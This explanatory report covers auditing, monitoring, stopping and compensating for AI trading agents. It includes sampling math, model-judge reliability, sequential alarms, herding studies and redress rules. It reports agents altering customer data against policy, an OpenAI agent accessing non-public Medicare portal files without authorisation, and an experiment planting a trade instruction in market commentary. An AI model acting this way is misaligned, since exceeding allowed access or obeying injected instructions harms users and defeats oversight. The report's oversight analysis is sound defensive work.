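If 1% of the actions in a record of 100,000 broke a rule, a random sample of 300 would miss all 1,000 violations about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 300 is therefore still compatible with about 1,000 violations. For any clean sample, the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering the limit to 100 violations would take a clean sample of about 3,000.

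The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. Checking all 100,000 actions wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer or program that can't recognise a type of violation will miss every instance of it.

Some actions are too important to leave to chance. AS 2315 tells auditors to examine individually any item for which the risk of sampling isn't justified, such as one large enough to matter by itself. For a trading agent, this would include every transfer to an outside account, since a single bad one could empty the account for good. The auditor can then take a bigger share of large purchases than of small ones:

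| Group | Actions | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers to outside accounts | 500 | 500 | 3 | 3 |
| Purchases above $3,000 | 9,500 | 600 | 12 | 190 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,400 | 16 | 493 |

The auditor has to scale up each group separately, which gives 493 violations, a rate of about 0.5%. Dividing 16 by 1,400 would give 1.1%, more than twice as high, because the sample overrepresents riskier actions. The estimate is rough because the 300 violations in the last group are extrapolated from a single case, and the true number in that group could be under 10 or over 1,600.

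### Rules that need judgment

A program cannot decide whether a trade was "in the client's interest". Firms often give such questions to a model judge, a language model that reads the record and gives a verdict, and then report how often it agrees with people. That percentage can be misleading. If two reviewers each approve 95% of cases at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use kappa, which adjusts for chance:

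kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model judge and a simple program checked whether 1,917 agents' answers were supported by their records, and they agreed 77.6% of the time. But both usually found no support. The program found it in 20.9% of cases and the judge in 6.4%, so chance alone would produce 75.4% agreement, and kappa was only 0.09.

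People struggle with broad questions too. Im and a colleague read 120 customer-service conversations and judged whether an agent had followed a written policy. Even after meeting to clarify the criteria, they agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Im also tested four automated methods against the final human verdicts, and none did better than answering "compliant" every time.

Model judges were particularly poor at noticing forbidden actions. In 11 of the conversations, the agent had changed a customer's data when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a booking against the policy. The main judge, a small older model, passed all 11. A check caught all 11 just by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than the main judge, passed six. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55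 conversations that the agent had handled correctly, so a firm using it this way would have to recheck most of its good cases.

People judge narrower questions more reliably, and models sometimes do too. Two researchers on Mishra's team almost always agreed on four specific rules, such as whether the agent had asked for explicit confirmation (kappa 0.985), but their model judge matched them only 39.6% of the time. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a model that applied specific criteria to a phone agent's work agreed closely with people (kappa 0.89). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges did well on single checks, such as whether a coding agent had read a file, but had trouble following everything an agent did through a long log. A judge that worked on someone else's rules may not work on a firm's own, so the firm should first test it on cases where the firm knows the answer.

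The evidence from finance is encouraging but limited. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people, five of them finance professionals, compared pairs of personalised investment advice. Their preferences matched those of the model judges 78.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. But people can agree on which advice is better even when neither piece suits the client.

The best approach is to divide the broad rule into smaller questions. The FCA did this for pension advice. A completed FCA review form asks, for example, whether the adviser had obtained the necessary information about the client's attitude to the risk of transferring, and has the reviewer record an answer and comments. For our client, "in her interest" could become:

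1. Did the agent have her current cash need, tax rate and attitude to risk?
2. After the trade, could she still pay her known expenses and tax?
3. Was an equivalent investment available at a lower cost?
4. Did the firm or one of its partners earn more from this trade than from the alternatives?
5. Could a competent adviser have recommended the trade on the facts available that day?

The first four questions are mostly factual, and a program or a model can help answer them. The fifth needs qualified people. Two reviewers should answer it separately, without knowing what happened to the price afterwards, and a third should examine the case if they disagree. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly advises financial firms to send strong disagreements between judges to an expert instead of averaging them. Some cases will still be undecidable, and the auditor should report how many.

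### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Zhao leaves auditor independence aside, but it affects how much anyone should trust the verdicts. If the team that runs the agent hires the auditor, it may not rehire one who finds many violations. The team can also influence the result without asking for anything improper, for example by suggesting an easy month to audit or supplying only its own log.

The firm usually has to pay for the audit, because few clients could afford a full one. But somebody other than the agent's team can choose the auditor. At US listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee. A firm that deploys agents could use a similar committee, agree the fee in advance and pay it regardless of the findings. The auditor should select the sample and get records directly from the broker. If the auditor uses a model as a judge, that model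 should come from a different company than the agent's model, since closely related models may make the same mistakes.

A client who brings her own agent has to arrange the audit herself. She could pay an adviser by the hour, preferably one who sells no investments and had no part in setting up the agent. Reviewing 20 decisions a year at 15 minutes each would take five hours and cost $750 at $150 an hour. That is roughly half of what Avanza would charge to manage the same $200,000, so the managed account may be the better choice, because a firm is also responsible for the decisions.

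Customers would pay much less if they pooled the cost. A $2 annual fee on 150,000 agent accounts, about the number Robinhood customers had opened by late September, would raise $300,000, enough for 8,000 reviews a year at the same hourly rate. The broker could collect the fee, but a regulator or an investors' organisation should choose the auditor, because a broker that earns more when agents trade more has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

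## Detecting harm that appears late

To find harm that its audit rules miss, a firm has to watch what happens to clients after the agent acts. Most problems take far too long to show up in clients' returns, the obvious thing to watch.

### Why returns are slow evidence

Suppose an agent trails its benchmark, a fund with the same mix of shares and Treasury bills, by an average of 2 percentage points a year. That would cost the hypothetical client about $4,000 a year on her $200,000. The gap varies from year to year, with a standard deviation, which investors call the tracking error, of 10 points. In about two-thirds of years, the agent will finish between 12 points behind the benchmark and 8 points ahead.

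Averaging over more years reduces this noise. After T years, the standard error of the average gap is the tracking error divided by √T. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so we need:

2 / (10 / √T) = 1.96, so T = (1.96 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 96 years

The client would be 157 by then, and the result would still be significant only about half the time, since luck can make the agent look better than it is. An 80% chance of detecting the problem would take 196 years.

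The calculation assumes that each year's gap is independent of the others, that the agent's disadvantage and tracking error never change, and that the benchmark carries the same risk as the account. The second assumption fails when the agent's model changes several times a year. The third fails if, for example, the agent holds 80% in shares and the benchmark 60%, and a rising market will then make a poor agent look skilful.

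Checking returns daily does not help, because a year of daily gaps adds up to the same annual gap. Combining many accounts may help, depending on how similar they are. If the firm has n clients and the correlation between any two clients' gaps is ρ, the time becomes:

T = 96 × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n) years

With 1,000 clients whose accounts are uncorrelated, this is about five weeks. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 48 years, and adding another million clients would barely shorten it. Accounts that run on the same model and buy the same shares are likely to be highly correlated.

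Returns can still expose very poor performance, since an agent that trails its benchmark by 20% a year reaches the threshold in about a year. They also show quickly whether an account is too risky, because daily figures do help to measure volatility. After 63 trading days, a firm can estimate an account's volatility to within about 18%, so it would soon notice an account that is twice as volatile as it should be.

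### Measures that move sooner

In its June draft, the FSB asks firms to monitor each use of AI in proportion to its importance and risk. Each day, a program can calculate the first four measures below for a trading agent, but complaints and reversals take at least a few weeks to accumulate.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The agent is trading too much | It rises when a new client first invests, and stays low if the agent keeps buying one falling share |
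| Concentration: the largest company's and sector's share of the account | Ordinary purchases have built a lopsided portfolio | It rises when a good investment does well, and misses a risk that several sectors share |
| Cash coverage: safe assets divided by planned withdrawals plus tax due | The client may have to sell shares at a bad time | It looks healthy if she hasn't told the firm about a new expense |
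| Accrued tax: the estimated tax on gains realised so far this year | A bill is building up that the account balance doesn't show | A large bill may simply follow a good year, and a small one may mean the agent has only losses |
| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to measure | They rise when markets fall, whatever the agent did, and many harmed clients never complain |
| Reversals: trades that the client or agent undoes within ten days | The agent misunderstood her, or keeps changing its mind | Mean reversion produces them by design, and a frightened client may reverse a good trade |

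These measures would have helped the client at the end of December 2026, when her screen showed a 25% gain. If everything was in shares, her cash coverage was zero, and she needed $72,000 for her expense and tax.

A firm should set the warning levels for each client and look at the measures together. High turnover with good cash coverage and little tax may only be wasteful, but high turnover with falling coverage needs attention that week. The firm should look at the worst accounts as well as the average. If 990 clients have twice the cash they need and ten have none, average coverage is 1.98 even though ten clients cannot pay their bills.

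### Complaints that have not arrived yet

Recent trades nearly always seem to cause fewer complaints than old ones, because clients have had less time to notice a problem. Insurers deal with the same delay when they estimate claims "incurred but not reported", which are for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. They use past years to estimate what share of claims usually arrives within a given time after the accident, then divide the claims received so far by that share to estimate the total.

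Suppose a firm's past records show that 20% of complaints about a trade arrive in the first month, 40% within two months, 70% within four and 90% within six. At the end of November, it has these figures:

| Month of trade | Complaints so far | Share expected by now | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| August | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| October | 8 | 40% | 20 |
| November | 4 | 20% | 20 |

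The corrected figures show no change, but a manager who looked only at the second column would conclude that the agent had improved enormously.

The November estimate is very uncertain. If complaints are independent, a count of 4 is consistent, at the 95% level, with an underlying average of 1.1 to 10.2 first-month complaints. Dividing by 0.2 gives a final total of roughly 5 to 51. For October, with 8 complaints received and 40% of the total expected so far, the range narrows to about 9 to 39. The firm should report the range, because a manager who sees only "20" may treat it as a fact.

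The range also assumes that the old delay pattern still applies. If the firm adds a complaint button to its app and 40% of complaints now arrive in the first month, 4 complaints in that month suggest a total of 10, but the old pattern gives an estimate of 20. Slower complaints are more dangerous because they lead the firm to underestimate the problem. In a rising market, for example, clients may take longer to notice unsuitable trades. If only 10% of complaints arrive in the first month, 4 complaints suggest a total of 40, twice the firm's estimate.

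To catch such a change, the firm can record the date of each trade and complaint, and check whether each month's trades follow the expected pattern. Under the old pattern, complaints should double between the first month and the second. If they rise only from 4 to 5, the pattern may have changed, but this would also happen by chance about 9% of the time. Several months of similar results would be much more convincing.

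Tax complaints need a separate estimate because their timing depends more on the time of year than on the age of the trade. A client may discover the tax on a June trade and a November trade on the same day in spring.

No correction to complaint figures can account for clients who never complain. A client who has paid 2% a year too much in trading costs may never know. So the firm should also contact a random sample of clients, including some who seem happy, and check whether their accounts still fit their circumstances. If it finds problems in 6 of 100 accounts and only one of those six clients had complained, its complaint figures may be missing most of the harm.

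### Following clients from the day they start

Harm to older clients can be hidden when new clients are counted with them. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent in June, and by December 20 of them, or 2%, no longer have enough cash for their planned expenses. That month another 3,000 people join, all with enough cash. The overall rate drops to 0.5%, although nothing has improved for the June clients.

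The firm should therefore group clients by start date and compare the groups after the same length of time, such as the June and December groups after six months each. It has to keep clients who close their accounts in the count. If the 20 clients in trouble leave and the firm drops them, the rate falls to zero even though the agent's worst results were among those clients.

Start dates alone cannot separate the agent's effect from the market's. If shares fall 30% in spring, complaints will rise for every group. The firm needs a comparison group that goes through the same market with a different agent, such as an older version or a simple program that follows fixed rules. It should assign clients at random, with their consent. If clients choose for themselves, those more willing to take risks may pick the newer agent, and their losses will partly reflect that willingness.

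A model update is a good opportunity for such a comparison. Before any client gets the new version, the firm should repeat its suitability tests and rerun perhaps 500 past decisions from the action log with both versions. If the versions choose differently in 60 cases, qualified reviewers can judge those cases without knowing which version made which choice. This takes days instead of months. The firm can then give the new version to half of its clients and follow both halves. It should treat the new version as a new agent, because a year without known problems under the old model is weak evidence about its replacement.

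### A stopping rule that allows repeated looks

A firm that checks its results every month will eventually see a worrying difference by chance. If it tests the accumulating data ten times, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The firm could wait until the end of the year and test only once, but any harm to clients would continue in the meantime.

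Sequential tests solve this problem by allowing the firm to look as often as it likes. Here is one for a model update:

1. The firm takes 2,000 clients, gives a random 1,000 of them the new version and keeps the others on the old version for a year.
2. It counts complaints about trades placed after the split, with at most one per client. If several clients in the same group complain about the same share in the same week, they count as one, because they may all be victims of a single mistake.
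3. A score starts at 1. Each complaint from the new version's group multiplies it by 4/3, and each complaint from the old version's group multiplies it by 2/3.
4. If the score reaches 20, the firm blocks further purchases by the new version that day and investigates.
5. If the agent sends money to a forbidden recipient or leaves a client unable to pay a planned expense, the firm does the same immediately, whatever the score.
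6. If the year ends without an alarm, the firm reports "no alarm" and the number of complaints in each group. It does not report that the new version is safe.

The multipliers come from comparing two possibilities. If the versions are equally good, each complaint has a 1/2 chance of coming from the new group. If the new version causes twice as many complaints, the chance is 2/3. A complaint from the new group is therefore (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3 times as likely under the second possibility, and one from the old group is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 times as likely.

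If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the firm checks the score every day.

With 19 complaints from the new group and 6 from the old, the score is (4/3)¹⁹ × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 20.8, and the firm has to act. With one fewer complaint from the new group, the score is 15.6, and the trial continues. Unless the update changes how quickly people complain, late complaints affect both groups in the same way, and the score needs no correction for them.

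This rule is slow. If the new version doubles the complaints, the score takes about 53 complaints on average to reach 20. If 2% of clients complain each year under the old version, the two groups together would produce 60 complaints a year, so the alarm would take nearly 11 months, or longer once we allow for late complaints. The firm can speed this up by including more clients or by running a second score on something more common, such as cash shortfalls. Two scores give two chances of a false alarm, so each would need a threshold of 40 to keep the total chance of one at 5%.

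The firm could also lower the threshold to 10, which would raise the alarm after about 41 complaints but with a 10% chance of a false alarm. That is reasonable if a false alarm only means keeping the old version for another month. The firm has to write down its chosen threshold before the trial starts.

### When many agents trade alike

Some harm can't be seen in any single account. Suppose a firm's agent buys $5,000 of a little-known company in the AI supply chain for each of 1,000 clients. Every order is within its limits, but together they total $5 million. If only $2 million of the shares normally trade in a day, the agent pushes the price up when it buys and down when it sells. Each client's log shows a reasonable purchase followed by a disappointing return.

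This firm can find the problem by adding up its own clients' orders, and it could prevent most of the problem by capping their combined purchases at, say, 5% of a share's normal daily trading volume. But it cannot see whether agents at other brokers are buying the same shares.

The best experimental evidence that they might comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, and measured how similar the remainder was across models.

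More capable models behaved more alike, but two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Using several suppliers may therefore protect a market less than expected. Better Markets, a US advocacy group, is concerned that three suppliers provided over 40% of financial firms' AI models in a UK survey, but the model comparison suggests that having more suppliers would not remove the problem.

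The researchers also calculated how much the models' individual quirks would cancel out in a large group. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were combined. The same mathematics limited the value of pooling accounts. Here, the correlation between models is about one half.

These results come from only seven models, several of them small or old. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

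Trading alike is not always harmful. In a simulated market for one share, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received the same commentary falsely claiming that the true value was 25% to 30% lower than it appeared, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow bad instructions.

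Other experiments are more reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated a classic study of herding with four language models in place of 32 finance professionals. Each trader got a private clue about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models relied on their own clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded it because of earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models usually traded against the crowd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) similarly found that models relied more on fundamental value than people did and did not produce large bubbles.

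These studies and the one by Ross and colleagues measure different things. Agents that never copy one another can still all sell at once if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. Hansen and Lee state that their definition of herding excludes this case. Each agent in their experiment had its own clue, whereas thousands of retail agents may read the same headlines.

A regulator cannot assume that what it knows about older trading algorithms applies to language-model agents. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Algorithms that learned by trial and error all withdrew even when the fund was sound, while language models never did, though they were unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling.

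### What has happened in real markets

The evidence from real markets is much more limited. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, Meng and Chen studied nearly a million holdings of institutional funds and found that portfolios became more similar as AI spread through the industry, especially at firms that used it more. This is a correlation, so something else may have caused the trend. The finding also concerns AI in general rather than agents that place their own trades.

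Central banks mostly describe a risk that has yet to materialise. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility. She said little in either about retail customers, who were only starting to connect agents to their accounts that spring.

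By November the warnings were stronger. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for others to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Eight days later, professional traders said that agentic traders were still "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They may be right about their own firms, but they have an interest in believing it.

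Simulations give some support to the fear of a crash. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, used the trading decisions of real language models to simulate a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. With 400 agents that sold when prices fell, a crash the size of the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed the effect. The figure of 400 agents is a poor guide to real markets, which are far larger and have many more kinds of trader. The evidence supports little more than the claim in the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) that correlated signals and exits are "mechanistically plausible risks".

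### Who could see the pattern

Each broker sees only its own customers' orders. An AI developer may see requests from customers of many brokers, but not necessarily which trades went through. An exchange sees the orders but usually not which came from agents. US regulators can follow share orders across brokers through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database, but it does not record which AI model chose a trade.

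Regulators could close much of this gap without collecting anyone's personal details. Brokers could mark each order that an agent chose, add a code for the model, and report daily purchases minus sales for each stock and model. These totals would show whether agents were acting together. If 10,000 agents each buy or sell $1,000 of a stock, independently and with equal probability, the total will typically be about $100,000 in net purchases or net sales. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two agents' choices, it will typically be about $3.2 million.

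Customers who bring their own agents complicate this, because the broker may not know which model they use. Wang and Saxena note that House Democrats raised herding among such agents in a June letter to the SEC, but the letter does not give the SEC the data. Central banks are first trying to learn what to look for. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are observing language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market, partly to identify what drives correlated behaviour.

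A large total would still not prove harm, since the agents may all be buying a share after good news that justifies a higher price. Regulators could check whether the price stays up. If it does, the agents probably helped it adjust to the news. If it repeatedly falls back within days, the agents are probably pushing prices above their true value, and their own clients are paying too much.

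## Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

A firm that suspects harm has to act before it knows the cause. Suppose the invented client's broker supplied her agent and runs the same agent for 1,000 people. In March 2027 a reviewer notices that it has kept no cash for her tax bill or her $60,000 expense. The broker can't yet tell whether this is one bad decision or a fault in every account. It should:

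1. **Block new risk.** The gateway rejects purchases, new standing instructions and transfers to outsiders, but still accepts sales that raise the cash she needs.
2. **Deal with orders in progress.** The broker cancels every unfilled order and waits for confirmation, because some may fill before the cancellation arrives.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** It suspends routine deletion of logs, and saves the model version, prompts and gateway rules before anyone changes them.
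4. **Find everyone affected.** It searches the log for the cause, not for losses. If 140 accounts have too little cash and only 90 have lost money so far, all 140 need attention, including any that clients have since closed.
5. **Notify them.** It tells each client what happened, what it has blocked and what she must do by when.
6. **Unwind what it can.**
7. **Compensate for the rest.**
8. **Change the limit that failed.** It adds tax to the reserve rule, replays the old log to check that the new rule catches all 140 accounts, and restarts with a small group.

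### Why an abrupt stop can cause a loss

Turning off the model prevents new decisions, but orders it has already placed stay in the market. Suppose the agent left three orders, each to buy $5,000 of shares if prices drop 5%. If prices fall that far the next morning, all three will fill and the client will have $15,000 less cash just when she needs it. Cutting off the gateway's access to the account would be worse, because the broker might then have no quick way to cancel the orders.

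Stopping the agent can also remove protection for the client. The agent may have been monitoring a share to sell it after a 10% fall. Stopping the agent cancels that sale unless it had already placed the order with the broker. If the client has borrowed to invest, the agent may also have been adding money to her account to meet the lender's requirements. If nobody takes over these payments, the lender can sell her holdings at a bad price.

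Selling everything at once can also lose money. If the agent holds shares in little-known companies and a rushed sale lowers their prices by 3%, selling $200,000 of them costs $6,000. The client needs only $72,000 for her expense and tax, and raising that much would cost $2,160. The broker can sell the rest more slowly. These sales won't add to her tax as long as the gains stay below the $50,000 of losses the agent has already realised in 2027.

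Some sales increase risk. For example, selling an option that gains value when shares fall leaves the client more exposed. For each order, the gateway can calculate how much the account would lose if all shares fell 40%, with and without the order, and accept only orders that reduce this loss without lowering the reserve. A person or a simple program should choose what to sell, because the broker now doubts the agent's judgment.

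### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. It opened public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government later released its emails and messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline.

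| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |

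OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. It sent the report to an address for public tip-offs, where no one noticed it for nearly 36 hours.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, but Kwon said it had learned that it is better to give partial information, and to use the right channels so that the relevant parts of government hear about it. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI now intends to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite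 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

A legal deadline could have shortened the last four weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. It found no equivalent US law. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But because such a deadline starts when a company learns of a problem, only better monitoring could have shortened the preceding eight weeks.

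The client's broker should send her a first notice within a day, even if the broker can tell her only that the agent failed to set aside cash, that purchases have stopped and that her tax is due on 15 April. The broker should also tell her when she will hear more.

### Undoing trades and transfers

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" only if its price was far from the market price, and a broker generally has to request this within 30 minutes. An unsuitable purchase at a fair price doesn't qualify. Unwinding it usually means selling at the current price, which prevents further losses but doesn't recover past ones.

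Reversing a sale can delay a tax deduction. If the agent sold shares at a loss and the broker buys them back within 30 days, US tax law disallows the loss for now and adds it to the cost of the new shares, so the client gets the benefit only when she sells them. To avoid this, the broker could wait 31 days or buy a different fund with similar risks.

Transfers on a blockchain are much harder to undo. A bank keeps its own ledger and can correct an entry. On a public blockchain, many independent computers keep copies of the same ledger and accept any valid transfer signed with the sender's private key, whether or not the sender meant to make it. Later transactions build on the transfer, and reversing it would normally require control of most of the network's computing power or staked money, so the sender depends on the recipient to send the money back.

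The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can, however, freeze them, and an exchange can freeze the recipient's account if the money arrives there. A court can also order the recipient to repay if someone can identify them. The firm should therefore contact the issuer and any relevant exchange within minutes, although the money may still be lost.

### Working out the compensation

The usual aim is to put the client where she would have been with a suitable investment. Suppose that in June 2026 a suitable portfolio would have kept $60,000 in Treasury bills and put $140,000 in a broad share fund, and that the fund rose by a little over 4% by March. Ignoring interest, she would have $206,000, with no tax due on the rise because she hadn't sold anything. Her actual account holds $200,000 and she owes $12,000:

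compensation = $206,000 − $188,000 = $18,000

The tax accounts for $12,000 of this and missed growth for $6,000. A broker that offered only to pay her tax bill would leave her $6,000 short.

The broker could object that she also has $50,000 of losses to set against future income and gains. If she has no further gains, these losses will save her up to $12,000 in tax by 2043, worth about $8,600 today at a 4% discount rate, or less if her tax rate falls when she retires. It would be reasonable to deduct a cautious estimate from the award rather than the full $12,000, because the savings would come later and she may never receive them all.

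Nobody can know exactly what she would have bought instead. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Compensation for investment complaints*, the UK body that settles individual complaints against financial firms may use a suitable alternative that the firm and client discussed, or assume that she kept an investment she already held. Otherwise it usually chooses a benchmark that fits her circumstances and aims at the time:

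| Client's aims when she got the advice | Usual benchmark |
|---|---|
| Little or no risk to her capital | Average rate on one-year fixed-rate bonds |
| A cautious level of risk | Half the bond rate, half the index below |
| Some risk, for example partly in shares | An index of shares, bonds, cash, property and other investments |

None of these rows fits our client well. She can take no risk with $60,000 but a good deal of risk with the rest, so a fairer comparison would use the bond rate for the $60,000 and a share-based benchmark for the rest.

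People who decide these cases can disagree about the comparison. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4945327*, an adviser had moved Mrs M into a much more expensive pension without good reason. The ombudsman decided that she should have stayed in her old pension and switched to a portfolio that matched her revised attitude to risk. The ombudsman therefore ordered a different calculation from the one the service's investigator had proposed.

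US arbitrators have more freedom. A FINRA panel could award her $12,000 if it counted only the money she lost, or $18,000 if it compared her account with a well-managed one. The panel doesn't have to explain its choice unless both sides ask it to in advance, so her award would be harder to predict.

### Keeping hindsight out

The decision-maker should choose the comparison portfolio using only what the firm knew, or should have known, in June 2026, and then value it using later prices. If shares had risen 30%, the suitable portfolio would be worth $242,000 and she would be owed $54,000. If they had fallen 20%, it would be worth $172,000, less than the $188,000 she has, so she would get nothing for investment losses even though the agent's choices were just as unsuitable.

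Without this rule, each side could wait for the results and then choose the comparison that suited it. The client could claim she would have bought the year's best fund, and after a good year for shares the broker could claim that the client would have kept everything in cash.

From October 2026 the rules of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service state explicitly that it considers only the law, rules, codes and good practice relevant at the time of the act. *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing practice. The ombudsman can also dismiss a complaint that is purely about performance, but does not intend to if there is any sign of unsuitability. Our client should therefore complain that the agent put money she needed in 18 months into shares, not just that it lost money.

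A case involving human advice to clients of the same age shows how this works. A firm advised a retired couple, both 61, to invest about £95,000 in August 2021, and they lost £12,000. The ombudsman upheld their complaint because the advice did not suit their circumstances and tolerance for risk, according to Nazir in *Financial Ombudsman rules against M&G Wealth Advice in mis-selling complaint*.

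The UK ombudsman typically adds interest to the investment loss, at the Bank of England's base rate plus one percentage point for complaints referred to it since January 2026. If a client had to borrow because her money was missing, the ombudsman may use the interest on that loan instead. When nobody can sell an investment, the ombudsman usually values it at zero, has the firm pay in full and transfers the investment to the firm. This would work well for a client whose agent bought an untradeable crypto token.

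Indirect losses are harder to prove. In CIFO's *CS16 000179*, a Channel Islands ombudsman compensated Mrs C for unsuitable advice. He awarded her what £25,000 would have earned in a balanced portfolio, minus £6,120 of income she had received, plus £300 for inconvenience. But he refused to compensate her for a missed business opportunity because there was too little evidence that the advice had caused her to miss it.

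### Who should pay

**The customer** chose to use an agent, turned off approvals and would have kept any profits. She can also limit her loss by giving the agent less money. All five platforms that Finder reviewed put the risk of loss on her in their terms, even for Coinbase Advisor, which is registered as a fiduciary. This is fair when the agent correctly carries out a precise instruction, but much less fair when the loss comes from a fault she had no way to see.

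A broker that supplies the agent can add a reserve rule more easily than thousands of customers can watch their own accounts, and it can spread the cost of losses. If 1% of 150,000 customers each lost $1,000 through the agent's errors, paying them all would cost $10 per customer. Better Markets argues that a company should be responsible for the actions of an agent it deploys. It cites a tribunal that made Air Canada honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented, although the airline had called the chatbot "a separate legal entity". The case supports a claim against a broker over its own agent, but gives weaker support to a claim over an agent the customer brought herself. Making brokers pay for losses caused by outside agents would also let customers take large risks at other people's expense.

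**The developer.** If one model misreads "aggressive" at twenty brokers, only its developer can correct the model for all of them. Liability for the losses would give the developer a strong reason to test for such errors. But the developer may not know about the $60,000 expense, and its terms may cap what it owes. Product liability law is also poorly suited to these cases, because US courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial losses, and the EU's new rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, exclude them.

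Better Markets favours joint liability for companies along the supply chain, because each controls only part of the system. Suppose an arbitrator blames the broker for half of the $18,000 loss, the developer for 30% and the client for 20%. The client bears $3,600. With joint liability, she can collect the other $14,400 from whichever company is easier to reach, and the two companies divide it between themselves. This protects her if the developer is bankrupt or abroad, but a small broker could have to pay for a large developer's mistake.

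Commercial deals between the companies make it harder to decide who is responsible. In an example from National Law Review, an agent told to find the best mortgage applies to a more expensive lender that pays the agent's platform for referrals. The platform is the obvious party to hold responsible, but a lender that pays to influence agents shares the blame.

The best general rule is that whoever controlled the cause of the loss should pay for it, with joint liability when the client can't tell which company that was. Under this rule, she would recover most of her loss if her broker's agent didn't account for the tax, but she would probably recover nothing today if her own outside agent made that mistake.

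The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) won't cover the loss either. It protects customers when a US brokerage fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 each, including at most $250,000 for cash. According to Finder, it doesn't cover falls in value or bad advice. All the client's shares are still in her account, so SIPC has nothing to replace.

### Disputing a charge

Suppose the client lets her agent use her bank account to pay for a $20 news service, and it buys a $900 data subscription instead. She should first ask the seller for a refund, because the bank may owe her nothing.

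Because she shared her credentials, a US bank will generally treat the payment as authorised. Under Regulation E, the rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, this changes once she tells the bank that the person she gave access to no longer has permission. She should therefore notify the bank as well as disconnect the agent. Regulators wrote the rule with people in mind, so a bank could argue that the agent is only a tool and that she made the payment herself, which would also leave her without a refund.

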